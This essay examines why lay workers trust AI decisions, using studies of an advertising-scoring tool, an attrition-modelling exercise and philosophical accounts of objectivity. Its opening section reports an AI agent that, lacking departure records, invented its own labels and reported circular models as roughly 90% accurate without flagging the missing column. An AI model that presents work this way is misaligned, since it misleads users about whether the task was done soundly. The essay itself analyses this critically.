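# Why Non-Expert Workers Trust AI Decisions: Perceived Objectivity, Good Results and Checking

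## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI tool because they expect it to do what they need. Office workers use AI to analyse data, score designs and look up company policy. Many of them are lay users, meaning they have no expertise in AI, though they may be experts in the work the tool helps them with. A lay user can come to regard a tool as trustworthy because it seems objective and delivers results, without ever checking whether its decisions were correct.

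Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found that a user may know little about work that looks finished. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour for a data-science exercise with an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out work in several steps. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants were told in writing that the data did not show who had actually left. One of them, a senior designer with little experience of data science, sent the agent two messages. He pasted in the instructions and asked for a plan, and later he asked whether the prototype met the requirements. "As I don't know ... I will let AI do it," he said. His notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary, got full marks for completeness. But he scored zero on the questions about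 how it worked, and he had not realised that the data lacked the essential column showing who had left.

His model had an easy-to-miss flaw. The data had no record of departures, so the agent had built a stand-in for "left the company" from other columns, and had then used those same columns to predict it. If the stand-in counts anyone with few meetings and few emails as a leaver, for example, a model given meetings and emails will identify the leavers almost every time, but this is not evidence about who resigns. In the researchers' trials, the agent produced such models by default, with accuracy of about 90% or more. The designer would probably have had the same experience in that half hour if the model had been sound.

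### Trusting a tool and relying on it

The standard definition of trust comes from research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", which requires having something at stake. The person trusting expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman distinguished this willingness to take a risk from actually taking one.

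Mayer and colleagues were writing about trust between people, and some philosophers deny that the concept applies to machines. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later research builds on, nevertheless applies it to automation. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. A clerk who lets a payment go through because a tool recommended it has relied on the tool, whatever the clerk thinks of it.

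Trust makes reliance more likely, but so do other things, most plainly workplace rules. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 graphic designers at an online advertising company, where a tool the researchers call AdScoreAI scores each draft advertisement for how well it is likely to perform. Designers must keep revising until the draft beats the score of the project's best current advertisement. One of the most experienced designers had seen an image of the Earth exploding score highly in a campaign aimed at women, and asked, "How on earth can I trust an AI that makes such evaluations?", but still has to meet the tool's requirement. (Most of the researchers work for the company that built the tool, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate such complaints.) Another designer used to push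 scores as high as possible, then watched how the advertisements actually performed, and now aims only to pass. When a rule compels reliance, a loss of trust shows only in the choices the rule leaves open, such as how far to exceed the required score.

Like a rule, a lack of alternatives can make people rely on AI without trusting it, as Mayer and colleagues had noted about cooperation between people. The least trusting participant in the attrition exercise, also a designer, could not do the work herself. She said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," and rated her confidence in the result at one out of five.

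People also trust without relying, most clearly when the stakes are high. In the 2025 conceptual paper *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues point out that people who highly trust a system may still do the task themselves if they think the risks are high. One of the more trusting designers in Ma and colleagues' study said that if he had to present a result to leadership and answer for it, he "would not just one-shot it", meaning he would not let the agent produce it in a single go. He spent the session asking questions and built almost nothing. The most trusting participant, a product manager with strong data skills, explored the data and steered the agent by hand.

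A firm therefore cannot infer its employees' trust in AI from usage statistics. A survey about trust, in turn, does not show what employees do with the output. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but changed their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either.

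### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Trust is the user's attitude toward a tool, while trustworthiness is a property of the tool itself. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish between actual and perceived trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness is how well a system meets the standards of the person depending on it, for a particular task at a particular time. Perceived trustworthiness is how well that person thinks the system meets them.

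On this account, whether a tool is trustworthy for someone depends on the standard that person applies and how well the tool works for them, not just on its overall accuracy. If the standard is that a diagnostic tool should do better than its user would unaided, then in Schlicker and colleagues' example a novice might be content with 85% accuracy where an expert would want 95%. Similarly, a skin-cancer classifier that was right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin would meet a 90% standard for people with light skin but not for people with dark skin.

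Trustworthiness is still not a matter of opinion, because once the standard is fixed, whether the tool meets it doesn't depend on what the user believes. At work, the user seldom sets that standard alone. A new accounts clerk might find a tool that gets 85% of invoices right a great improvement, but suppliers who go unpaid because of its errors will want a higher standard.

Users can overestimate or underestimate an AI system's trustworthiness because they have to infer it from signs such as polished output or a familiar brand. In the attrition exercise, participants who reported more trust beforehand tended to be more confident in their output afterward (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly), but the graders did not find their output any better. The exercise included only twenty people at one company, so it cannot establish a general rule.

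### Performance, process and purpose

What could a user's trust rest on? Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information:

- **Performance** is what the tool achieves, now and in the past: how reliably it does what the user wants.
- **Process** is how the tool works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is what the designers made the tool for, and whether people are using it for that.

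The advertising designers could see some of these much better than others. They could follow how their advertisements did after release, and one described trusting the tool more when a high-scoring advertisement did well and less when it did badly. They partly understood the tool's purpose, which is to predict how audiences will respond, not to judge beauty. Many relied on the tool for effectiveness and judged the look of the design themselves. They could not see the process by which the tool reached its scores. AdScoreAI is a set of neural networks that engineers trained on roughly 100,000 past advertisements, and it gives the designer a single number with no reasons, which several found stressful or wasteful.

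Most lay users are in this position or a worse one. The only basis for trust they can see is performance, and even that may be only apparent, as with the accuracy figure of a circular attrition model.

According to Lee and See, however, people infer the other two bases, taking good performance as a sign of a sound process and a sound process as a sign of the designers' good intentions. The belief that a tool is objective is often an inference of this kind, since it concerns how the tool arrives at its decisions, which the people who hold the belief mostly cannot observe. Lee and See also note that trust tends to be volatile when it has a single basis and steadier when it has several.

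### Two ways of being a layperson

Users can lack knowledge of AI, of the task, or of both. The experienced advertising designers lack only knowledge of AI. They cannot explain how the tool produces its score, but they can see when the text in a winning draft is hard to read. A newcomer to the same company lacks both kinds of knowledge. One designer who had joined without experience was grateful for the tool because it "compensates for my lack of experience and knowledge".

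People who know little about AI do not know what kinds of mistake to expect. In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their use of chatbots for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). Most knew that chatbots produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. A few seem to have learned it from the questionnaire. One of them, who had been using ChatGPT to summarise texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

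Someone who lacks knowledge of the task may instead see a mistake on the screen and not recognize it. Fifteen participants in Ma and colleagues' study managed to train a model. Eleven of the models had the circular flaw, and none of the people who made them noticed. The only two participants who spotted or avoided the flaw were data scientists.

But four of the eleven who missed it also counted as experts, based on their own ratings of their experience and skill. Three of the eight experts in the study could answer none of the questions about what they had built, and the researchers observed that such experts had left the work almost entirely to the agent. Knowing the task helps only if users check the work. Experts can also rely on AI too little. Ogawa and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices relied heavily on AI advice, while experts tended to dismiss it even when following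 it might have improved their results.

### Assumed, checked and calibrated trust

Trust is assumed when the user has not tested whether the tool's decisions are correct. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of AI in a company's human resources work, some employees believed an in-house tool's answers because the answers came through an approved company system, not because they had looked at the sources. Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) surveyed 459 people in India for *Because AI is 100% right and safe*. Of these, 79.2% indicated that they accept AI decisions, and the researchers concluded that AI had authority over people's actions without adequate evidence of what the systems could do.

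Trust is checked when it rests on comparing the tool's decisions with an independent standard. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 of the 15 participants found that they had to keep rebuilding their trust through verification, and one compared the tool's claims with established facts. Some of the checking was less rigorous and relied on a gut feeling that drew on professional experience. Such a feeling is an independent standard only to the extent that the experience covers the case.

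Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the tool can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. For example, an office worker has calibrated trust in a chatbot if they depend on it to shorten emails, which it does well, but not to supply legal citations, which it does badly.

Caution alone does not show that a person's trust is calibrated. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," and put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This is prudent because higher stakes call for a more accurate tool, but they do not change how often the tool is right. To match trust to the tool, the respondent would need some idea of its error rate, and many people have little evidence of it. In the same survey, 14% were unsure whether they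 had ever received a false answer. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

Workers who check a tool's decisions do not always have better-calibrated trust than those who don't. A clerk who never tests a tool, and trusts it almost completely, is well calibrated if the tool happens to be almost always right. A more careful clerk might check three decisions, find all three correct and conclude that the tool makes no mistakes. But if the tool gets one decision in ten wrong at random, all three will be correct about 73% of the time.

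### Overreliance, automation bias and ground truth

Overreliance is acting on a wrong output that the user should have rejected. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The term applies to particular acts, so following a correct output for no good reason is not overreliance, even though the user was lucky that the output was correct.

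Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over evidence against it. For example, a clerk might pay 12,000 euros because a tool read that amount from an invoice, even though the paper copy on the desk says 1,200. It is less clear whether the attrition exercise shows this bias. Participants had the warning about the missing column in front of them, yet eight of the 20 could not say afterwards whether the data contained that column. They may have discounted the warning because the agent carried on. They may also just not have read it closely, in which case they never weighed it as evidence and automation bias would not explain the result.

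To tell whether an output is wrong, someone needs ground truth, which is the right answer obtained from somewhere other than the tool. For a model that predicts which employees will leave, the ground truth is the personnel records of who left. Ogawa and colleagues contrast medicine and law, where researchers can test decisions against known answers, with creative design, where goals are open-ended. Clicks eventually show whether people responded to an advertisement, but there is no comparable record of whether it was a good design.

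The attrition data had no ground truth. The agent created its own labels, so the accuracy figure compared the agent's output with labels it had made itself. The senior designer's only attempt to check the work had the same problem, because he asked the agent that had done it. Another participant had agents criticise each other's output. Both participants submitted complete notebooks, and neither found the flaw.

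## What workers say about why they trust an AI tool

People who have never compared a tool's decisions with the right answers may still have reasons for trusting it, and the simplest way to learn those reasons is to ask them. Ogawa and colleagues' interviews with 12 advertising designers are especially informative because all of the designers had worked at the company for at least two years, had to use AdScoreAI for every design, and talked about it for an hour or more each.

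The company is in Japan, has about 200 employees and introduced the tool in 2020. A designer typically finishes about nine advertisements a day, spending about 50 minutes on each, and usually no other designer looks at them before they go to the sales department. The researchers interviewed the designers by video in September and October 2024. They asked how the designers felt about the score and what they did with it, but avoided asking directly whether they trusted the tool, because people mean different things by "trust". Trust often came up anyway. The English quotations may separate trust from reliance more sharply than the designers did, since Japanese speakers often use the two words interchangeably.

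The reasons that these designers and people in similar studies gave fall into six groups:

- The tool has no personal preferences.
- It has learned from a lot of data.
- It has worked before.
- Other people have approved it.
- I know less than it does.
- There is no time to do anything else.

### No preferences and a lot of data

One designer, identified as P6, found machines "less arbitrary" than people because their scores come from "vast amounts of data rather than preferences". P6 said that designers' and salespeople's preconceived ideas about what is in fashion can get in the way, and added, "I think AI is fairer in that sense."

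This combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. A tool with no taste of its own can still learn from poor data, and a large collection of data can reflect the tastes of the people who produced it. P6's example is more convincing than the general claim. A woman in her twenties designing an advertisement for men in their sixties can't rely much on her own taste. P6 had no 60-year-old man to ask, and so would rely on the AI. AdScoreAI takes the target audience as an input and has learned from how past audiences responded, so it may well contain information about older men that she lacks. How much depends on how many of the advertisements in its training data went to men of that age, and she can't tell that from the score.

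P3, a designer, was more guarded. They believed that data alone cannot measure design, and valued the score for that reason, as a view of the work "through data alone". But P3 also reported that they now rarely disagreed with the scores, and accepted a high one even when they thought differently, because it indicated effectiveness "from an objective standpoint".

People who have never used such a tool may expect the same impartiality. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get a donated kidney. At the end they asked whether AI could help medical professionals decide. Five participants thought AI could be objective or impartial, and three others thought it could keep human biases out of the decision. Some had noticed their own bias during the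 interview, such as favouring patients with dependents because they were parents themselves, and imagined a machine would do better.

One participant also hoped that if "the computer can do the cold math", they could follow its answer and "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". But this participant would need to know that someone had programmed the computer to weigh the criteria fairly, and also worried that AI might be biased against marginalised groups. Of the 20 participants, 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight, so believing that a machine could be impartial did not usually mean wanting to leave the decision to it. The participants had to imagine the system, so their answers show what people expect of AI before they have any experience of it in that role.

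Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and impartial than people. This expectation also appears in newer interviews. For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers asked people about interviews conducted by an AI system. One participant thought AI might reduce interviewers' favouritism towards people they have something in common with. Another noticed the bot slanting what people told it, and said that it "kind of spun its own, I guess, bias".

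A lawyer interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) criticized this belief as a mistake other people make. The lawyer said people sometimes give AI "an unnecessary and undeserved veneer of neutrality and objectivity", although the models and their data "reflect our own biases". The researchers interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked in journalism, law, medicine, or public health and welfare, or who had studied such work closely. These people are a poor guide to what lay users think, because half had an advanced or expert familiarity with AI and the researchers recruited partly from people who had published articles about AI in their field.

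Another participant in that study, who worked in public health, gave an example of what the lawyer meant. The participant asked a model for analogies to explain vaccines to different communities. It used a soccer game for Latino and Hispanic readers and a bulletproof vest for Black readers. When the participant tried again later, the model no longer did this. The prejudice was visible in the text, but if a tool like AdScoreAI had a similar fault, the designer would see only a number that was a little too high or too low.

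### The same machine, seen from the other side

Some people agree that a machine has no preferences and trust it less for that reason. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held five three-hour workshops with 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. After about an hour of explanation and questions about AI, the participants discussed hypothetical cases in which an organisation was choosing a system to diagnose strokes, screen job applicants, score credit or help with law enforcement.

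The participants pictured AI much as P6 did, as something that applies fixed criteria without emotion. They thought this made it good at mechanical tasks. An American participant, for example, saw no need for an explanation when a camera catches a car running a red light. Many thought the same trait was a serious weakness in decisions that involve judging a person. A German participant complained that a hiring system checks only whether the applicant has a degree or speaks foreign languages, and misses everything in between. The paper's title comes from a Finnish participant, who feared that AI would become "a cold, technical decision-maker" in cases that needed some humanity.

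Consistency worried some participants, though P6 might have counted it as fairness. One German participant pointed out that an applicant can now go to three institutions, which may each apply different criteria. If they all used the same AI system, an applicant rejected by one would be rejected by all of them.

P6 and the workshop participants may disagree because P6 uses the tool to make decisions about advertisements rather than people, while many of the participants were imagining themselves as the applicant or the borrower. Someone in that position may want an exception. Woodruff and colleagues call this "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. A designer who would welcome an impartial score for a banner might well object to one for their own job application.

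The workshops took place in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the picture of AI as a machine that answers only yes or no doesn't fit today's chatbots well. The professionals Yu and colleagues interviewed spoke more favourably of chatbots than of tools that give a single recommendation, because they could go back and forth with a chatbot as they would with a colleague. But people still trust AI more for some tasks than others. In interviews for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), one participant trusted AI for practical help at work but distrusted AI-written news. Another used AI drafts for unimportant work but checked specialised answers against academic sources when accuracy mattered.

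### Knowing less than the tool

The designers who praised AdScoreAI's objectivity tended to doubt themselves. Comparing their own judgment with the tool's, P6 said, "I trust myself less," and P11 said, "I don't trust my sensitivity." Their trust in the tool depended partly on their confidence in themselves, so a designer who loses confidence after a few failed advertisements may start to rely on the score more, even though it is no more accurate than before.

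Self-doubt can be reasonable. If P11's taste is a poor guide to what audiences click on, even a fairly weak prediction may improve on it. But someone who knows little about a subject is also badly placed to judge a tool that deals with it. A doctor told Yu and colleagues that clinicians with little knowledge of modern machine learning struggle to "judge what's a really good model". The researchers suggest that journalists may take to AI research tools more readily than doctors and lawyers because they often cover topics outside their expertise, while specialists feel more confident in their own judgment.

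Kapania and colleagues found a more general deference in India. Most earlier research had studied communities sceptical of AI, and they wanted to study a country where people see it as something to aspire to. They interviewed 32 people as well as running the survey in which 79.2% accepted AI decisions. They use "AI authority" to mean a power over people's actions that does not depend on adequate evidence, and they found it in four attitudes of vulnerability: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude.

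Of the four attitudes, forgiveness and self-blame matter most for whether users learn from a tool's mistakes. Suppose an app wrongly rejects someone's loan application. If they excuse the app because the technology is new, or assume they filled in the form badly, the mistake gives them no reason to trust the app less. Kapania and colleagues link the four attitudes to a higher tolerance for mistakes, and warn that the harm to people and society could be irreversible.

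Their study was about users in general, and employees might be less forgiving of a tool that makes their own work worse. It also came out in 2022, before chatbots were widely used. People have since had many more chances to see AI make mistakes, and most of Ryser and colleagues' respondents in the winter of 2024–25 knew that chatbots invent things. But those respondents lived mainly in German-speaking countries, so the difference between the two studies doesn't show that attitudes in India have changed.

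### Watching whether it works

Advertising designers can see how their work performs, so P11's trust in the AI depended on the results. P11 trusted it more when the higher-scoring of two advertisements also performed better.

An advertisement's actual performance is a real but noisy test of the tool, because an advertisement can do badly for reasons unrelated to its design and the tool predicts only what is likely. The designers responded to this uncertainty in different ways. P8 could not fully rely on the tool "because there's no certainty", and P12 had noticed that every advertisement they delivered beat the required score, yet some performed worse than the one they were meant to improve on. P6 accepted the score as a measure of potential, with actual performance showing the true effect. Ogawa and colleagues think that users react too strongly to single results, and suggest showing designers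 the tool's average performance to keep their trust steadier.

Other designers gained or lost trust before any audience had seen the work. P1 trusted the tool more after borrowing elements from the project's best current advertisement and seeing the score go up. This made the score look sensible, but it did not show that the new advertisement would do well, because the only evidence so far was the tool's own output. P5, the designer who had seen the exploding Earth get a high score, distrusted the tool on a similar basis, taking the score itself as proof that the tool was wrong.

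Both designers were judging the tool by whether its output matched their own opinion. So was a respondent to the survey in *Trusting AI to increase productivity?* (2026), who used generative AI as a second pair of eyes and wrote, "I don't trust it unless I was already happy with the results." This is a sensible way to catch gross errors but a poor way to assess a tool that is valuable because it corrects the user's taste, as P6 believed AdScoreAI was. If the tool's scores reflect something about audiences that designers don't know, some accurate scores will look odd to them, and so will some inaccurate ones. To tell which are accurate, the designers would have to run the advertisements with odd scores and see how they performed.

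### A reason to give other people

The score also helped the designers present and justify their work to other people. P6 said that "AI assures a certain level of effectiveness," and so could promise clients that an advertisement would work. P6 also got nervous about proposing bold ideas, but felt confident enough to present one if it scored well. When the sales team asked about the intention behind a design, P12 found it convenient to say that the choice came from the AI's results. P5 had no faith in the scores, but could still answer "Because it has a winning score" when asked why an advertisement had a particular image.

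P5's answer shows that a designer can cite a score as a reason without trusting it, as long as the sales team accepts it. An observer would see little difference between P5 and P6, since both meet the required score and cite it when asked.

The score also reassured P12 privately. P12 saw their own choices as subjective and felt that the AI added a further check: "AI chose it, so it must be good." Yet P12 had also noticed that winning scores did not always bring better results, and admitted often using "non-essential strategies" to get a design a winning score when time was short. A score raised this way still counted as a win, but it was weaker evidence that the design was good.

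Ogawa and colleagues were struck that the designers felt assured even though they knew the predictions were uncertain. Perhaps the designers took the score as a sign that they had done enough to hand the work over. P12 did not think that the AI took full responsibility, but said, "I feel like I'm backed up." P12 also saw a drawback, because "AI is doing part of the thinking that designers should be doing." P1 likewise thought it could count against designers if they could not explain their own choices.

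In other jobs, workers can't justify a decision as easily by saying that a machine made it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The five in finance were bankers and loan officers who worked with automated systems that approve or refuse loans. The system made the decision, but the worker had to explain it to the customer, who was unlikely to be satisfied with hearing that the computer had refused. The researchers say that these workers remained accountable for decisions they no longer had the authority to make.

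The lawyer who complained of a veneer of objectivity had met the same problem in court. Probation officers and other experts used to testify about how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and a defence lawyer could cross-examine them. Now the court may get a risk score from an AI system, and the lawyer asked, "what am I supposed to do with that score?" A number that nobody can question was convenient for a designer who would rather not explain an image, but in court it deprived the defendant of a protection. Another participant in Yu and colleagues' study, who worked on AI in law, said that a client will hold only the lawyer responsible for any mistakes.

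In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, some employees also trusted answers because they came from an approved company platform, even though one interviewee described telling users, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you." A medical participant in Yu and colleagues' study thought that clinicians were becoming more interested in AI, and mentioned that an institution had recently launched a secure language model for clinicians across its hospital to try. An employer's approval can be good evidence that a tool's answers are right if the employer has tested the tool on the relevant work, but it is weak evidence if the employer has tested only whether the tool keeps data secure.

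### No time

P3 explained why designers go along with the scores: "The real reason is that there's no time." P3 denied trusting the tool too much, calling it just "a means", but stopped once a design had passed the required score, which the designers call the baseline, believing that passing guaranteed some effectiveness. P9 also stopped at the baseline, but because "there's a rule" and because high scores had not always brought good results.

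The designers had nine advertisements to finish in a day, and many were glad that the AI ended their deliberations. P12 found it easier to let the AI choose when there were many projects. P9 compared it to a partner in decluttering, who helps a person throw out things they would rather keep. P7 used to ask colleagues what they thought of an image but no longer needed to, because "AI provides the correct answer". This saved time, but it also removed one of the few independent opinions the work might have received, since no other designer normally reviews it.

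Ten of the 12 designers were also unhappy about how long it took to adjust a draft until it passed. P1, who described the job as a "battle against time", felt more frustrated than grateful when a deadline was close. The two who did not complain, P6 and P11, were also the two the researchers quote as distrusting their own judgment. With so few people, this could easily be chance, but it would make sense if designers who trusted the score over their own judgment found the extra adjustments less of a waste.

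Speed also matters to people who use AI voluntarily. *Trusting AI to increase productivity?* reports that saving time and getting more done was the most frequent theme in open-ended survey answers, with 14 mentions, followed by human checking and supervision, with nine. Saving time is a reason to use a tool, but a fast tool can be wrong as often as a slow one. It becomes a reason to trust the tool's decisions only in P3's indirect sense, where someone who has no time to check an answer needs to believe it is probably good enough.

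### The designer who rejects the scores

P5 had been making advertisements at the company since before AdScoreAI arrived and never accepted it. Besides the exploding Earth, P5 complained that the tool favoured designs with hard-to-read text and rejected drafts without explaining what was wrong with them. With only a score for feedback, P5 did not feel they were improving as a designer. P5 said a generative AI that offered options to choose from would not have caused the same stress, so the objection was to a machine judging finished work rather than to AI in general.

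This reflected a disagreement about what design is. Many of the others left effectiveness to the AI and handled the look of the advertisement themselves. P6 had trusted the AI too much at first, before understanding this division. P5 could not divide the work this way, because P5 believed that designers make an advertisement effective by adjusting how it looks. P5 also disagreed with P6's view that designers should distrust their own reactions. P5 argued that people look at advertisements, and if the designer finds one dull, they will too.

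Ogawa and colleagues attribute the contrast to these philosophies and to the designers' confidence in their own abilities. Another possible explanation is that P5 had used AdScoreAI from the beginning, while many of the others had arrived later. In its early years the tool had a different design and much less training data, and its accuracy has improved since. Some of P5's distrust may have come from judging the early version accurately and never revising that judgment.

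Although hostile to the tool in some respects, P5 also saw a benefit. They thought that their own efficiency had gone down but that inexperienced people's had clearly gone up, "so it's good for the company overall". P5 thus considered the tool good enough for some users but worse than what others could manage unaided, which is a more discriminating view than either trust or distrust.

### What interviews can show

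Interviews are good at showing people's reasons and how they fit together. If a questionnaire had asked the designers to rate their trust from one to five, P12 might have answered four. The ratings would not have shown that P12 felt backed up by scores they knew were uncertain and had sometimes pushed up themselves, or that P5 quotes the winning score to colleagues without believing in it. Researchers need to know about such combinations before they design a better survey or experiment.

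Interviews are much less useful for showing how common a reason is. Ogawa and colleagues chose 12 designers who differed in experience, background and the kind of advertisement they made. This helps bring out a range of views, but the sample isn't representative even of one company. Ten of the 12 disliked the repeated adjustments, but that share may not hold for other designers. The researchers also acknowledge that designers who strongly disliked AI may have left the company or never joined it. Kapania and colleagues could put a figure on acceptance because they also ran a survey, but that figure still relies on what people said about themselves.

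What people say can also differ from what they do. A designer who claims to make small changes after the AI has chosen may rarely do so on a busy day, and an interviewer can't tell. The reasons people give may be afterthoughts, since people who are asked why they trust a tool will usually answer even if they had never thought about it. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), an interview study with people who design websites and apps, three participants said that while working with AI responses they "did not think to verify or find evidence". They had no reason at the time for accepting the responses, because the question had not occurred to them.

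The way an interview is set up can also affect the answers. Keswani and colleagues told their participants at the start that the study was about whether AI could help with kidney allocation, which may have encouraged them to look for ways it could. Woodruff and colleagues' participants first heard a presentation about trade-offs between accuracy and transparency, which sometimes exaggerated the differences to stimulate discussion. This may have prompted them to talk about explanations.

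The advertising study has a more serious problem of this kind. Three of its four authors, including both interviewers, worked for the company that developed AdScoreAI and owns the designers' employer. A manager picked the designers, none of whom declined, and they took part during working hours. The researchers got the managers to agree that nothing a designer said would affect that designer's evaluation, and they kept the recordings to themselves. But they accept that the designers may still have held back criticism, and that they themselves may have absorbed the company's way of thinking.

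This makes the designers' complaints more credible than their praise, since they had something to lose by complaining. Their praise for the AI's objectivity should be treated with the most caution, because the researchers seem to share the belief and recommend that companies emphasise the AI's "objective judgments based on extensive data" when teaching people to use it. Several designers believed the judgments were objective, but the interviews did not test whether they were.

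## What people mean when they call a machine objective

Two of the advertising designers who praised AdScoreAI's objectivity seem to have meant different things by the word. P6 liked that the tool had no preferences, while P3 took a high score as an objective sign that an advertisement would work. A tool can have no preferences and still be wrong about which advertisements work.

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight senses of "objective" and argues that none of them reduces to another. According to Douglas, all the uses share a persuasive force, roughly "I endorse this and you should too". A manager who calls a score objective is asking colleagues to trust it, often without saying why they should.

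For decisions that people make with an AI tool at work, five meanings matter most:

- The decision serves no personal interest. Nobody's likes, dislikes or hopes of gain influenced it.
- It treats like cases alike. Two identical applications get the same answer, whoever handles them and on whatever day.
- It rests on data, not on a hunch.
- It is free of value judgments. Nobody had to decide what matters more, or which mistakes are worse.
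- It is correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls "objective" a "success word" when it means correct, because an objective claim in that sense describes the world correctly. The word also has four other meanings, including impartial, so someone who has good reason to think a tool is impartial can easily come to believe it is accurate.

### Objective but wrong

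A manager who tossed a coin over each invoice would favour no supplier, and would still pay about half of the fraudulent ones.

Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. Douglas gives the example of a multiple-choice test, which anyone with the answer key can mark in the same way. But if the key has a wrong answer, every candidate who got that question right will lose a mark, and a second marker will repeat the mistake. Early thermometers raised a subtler version of this problem, because those filled with mercury, air and water gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists came to favour air because air thermometers agreed best with one another. This made them reliable, but not necessarily the closest to the true temperature.

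The circular attrition models in Ma and colleagues' exercise used plenty of data about employees, but none about who had left.

A decision can be correct without being objective in any other sense. A manager might hire a nephew out of family loyalty, and the nephew might turn out to be the best candidate.

Few decisions are free of value judgments. Suppose a tool estimates that an invoice has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Whether the firm should hold it back depends on how bad it is to pay a fraudulent invoice compared with delaying an honest one. If paying a fraudulent invoice is nine times as bad, the firm should hold back any invoice with more than a 10% chance of fraud, because at 10% the expected harm is the same either way (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. Two firms could therefore run the same model on the same data and treat this invoice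 differently, without either making a factual error. An accounts clerk who sees only the word "approved" may not know that anyone chose a cut-off.

Douglas makes the same point about fixed procedures in general. They remove the judgment of the person applying them, but their inputs and thresholds still reflect somebody's values. She thinks it is reasonable to use values to decide which errors are most important to avoid, as long as they don't replace evidence. No cut-off is neutral, so a user of the invoice tool should want one that suits the firm.

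People also describe chatbots as non-judgmental, which is a different claim. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue in *Irresponsible Counselors* that users experience a chatbot's advice as neutral, and they cite research in which people confided in chatbots partly because they were less afraid of embarrassment. A chatbot will not think less of someone for asking whether to quit their job, but its answer will still give some weight to pay, security and free time, which another adviser might weigh differently.

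### Machines without a will

The idea that a machine is objective because it wants nothing is older than computers. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces it to the nineteenth century through scientific atlases, the illustrated volumes that taught anatomists, botanists and others what to look for. Earlier atlas makers chose or composed a "typical" or "ideal" specimen, and they saw the judgment this required as the chief merit of their work. In the later nineteenth century, scientists began to worry that this judgment tempted them to draw what their theories led them to expect, so they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. In 1878 the French physiologist E. J. Marey looked forward to a science that replaced words with high-speed photographs and mechanically drawn curves.

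Daston and Galison use the term "mechanical objectivity" for the ideal of keeping the observer's will out of the record. Scientists praised machines for the virtues of a good worker, such as patience and constant alertness, but they also valued a machine's inability to interfere, which Daston and Galison call "freedom from will". They saw a machine's inability to judge as an advantage because they considered judgment the first step towards interfering.

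This kind of objectivity is different from accuracy, and the two aims can conflict. The older atlas makers worked hard to be accurate while relying openly on their own judgment. An unretouched photograph of one liver shows all that liver's oddities, so a drawing by an anatomist who has seen hundreds may be a better guide to livers in general.

P6's praise for scores without preferences belongs to this tradition, but AdScoreAI is not much like a camera. A camera records what is in front of it, although someone has to decide where to point it. AdScoreAI's scores are predictions, and its engineers first had to choose what it would predict and which past cases it would learn from. Nobody intervenes when the tool produces a score, but the score still depends on those choices.

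### Why officials turn to numbers

Daston and Galison describe scientists who distrusted themselves, while the historian Theodore Porter's 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* focuses more on experts whom other people distrusted. Porter's *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) restates the book's argument that impersonal rules are a response to distrust. Strong professions can rely on their members' judgment, while weaker ones have to show that they followed the rules.

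American accountants are one of Porter's examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that figures alone are often misleading and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. They largely lost to government regulators, who wanted standard categories because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. Porter observes that legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading.

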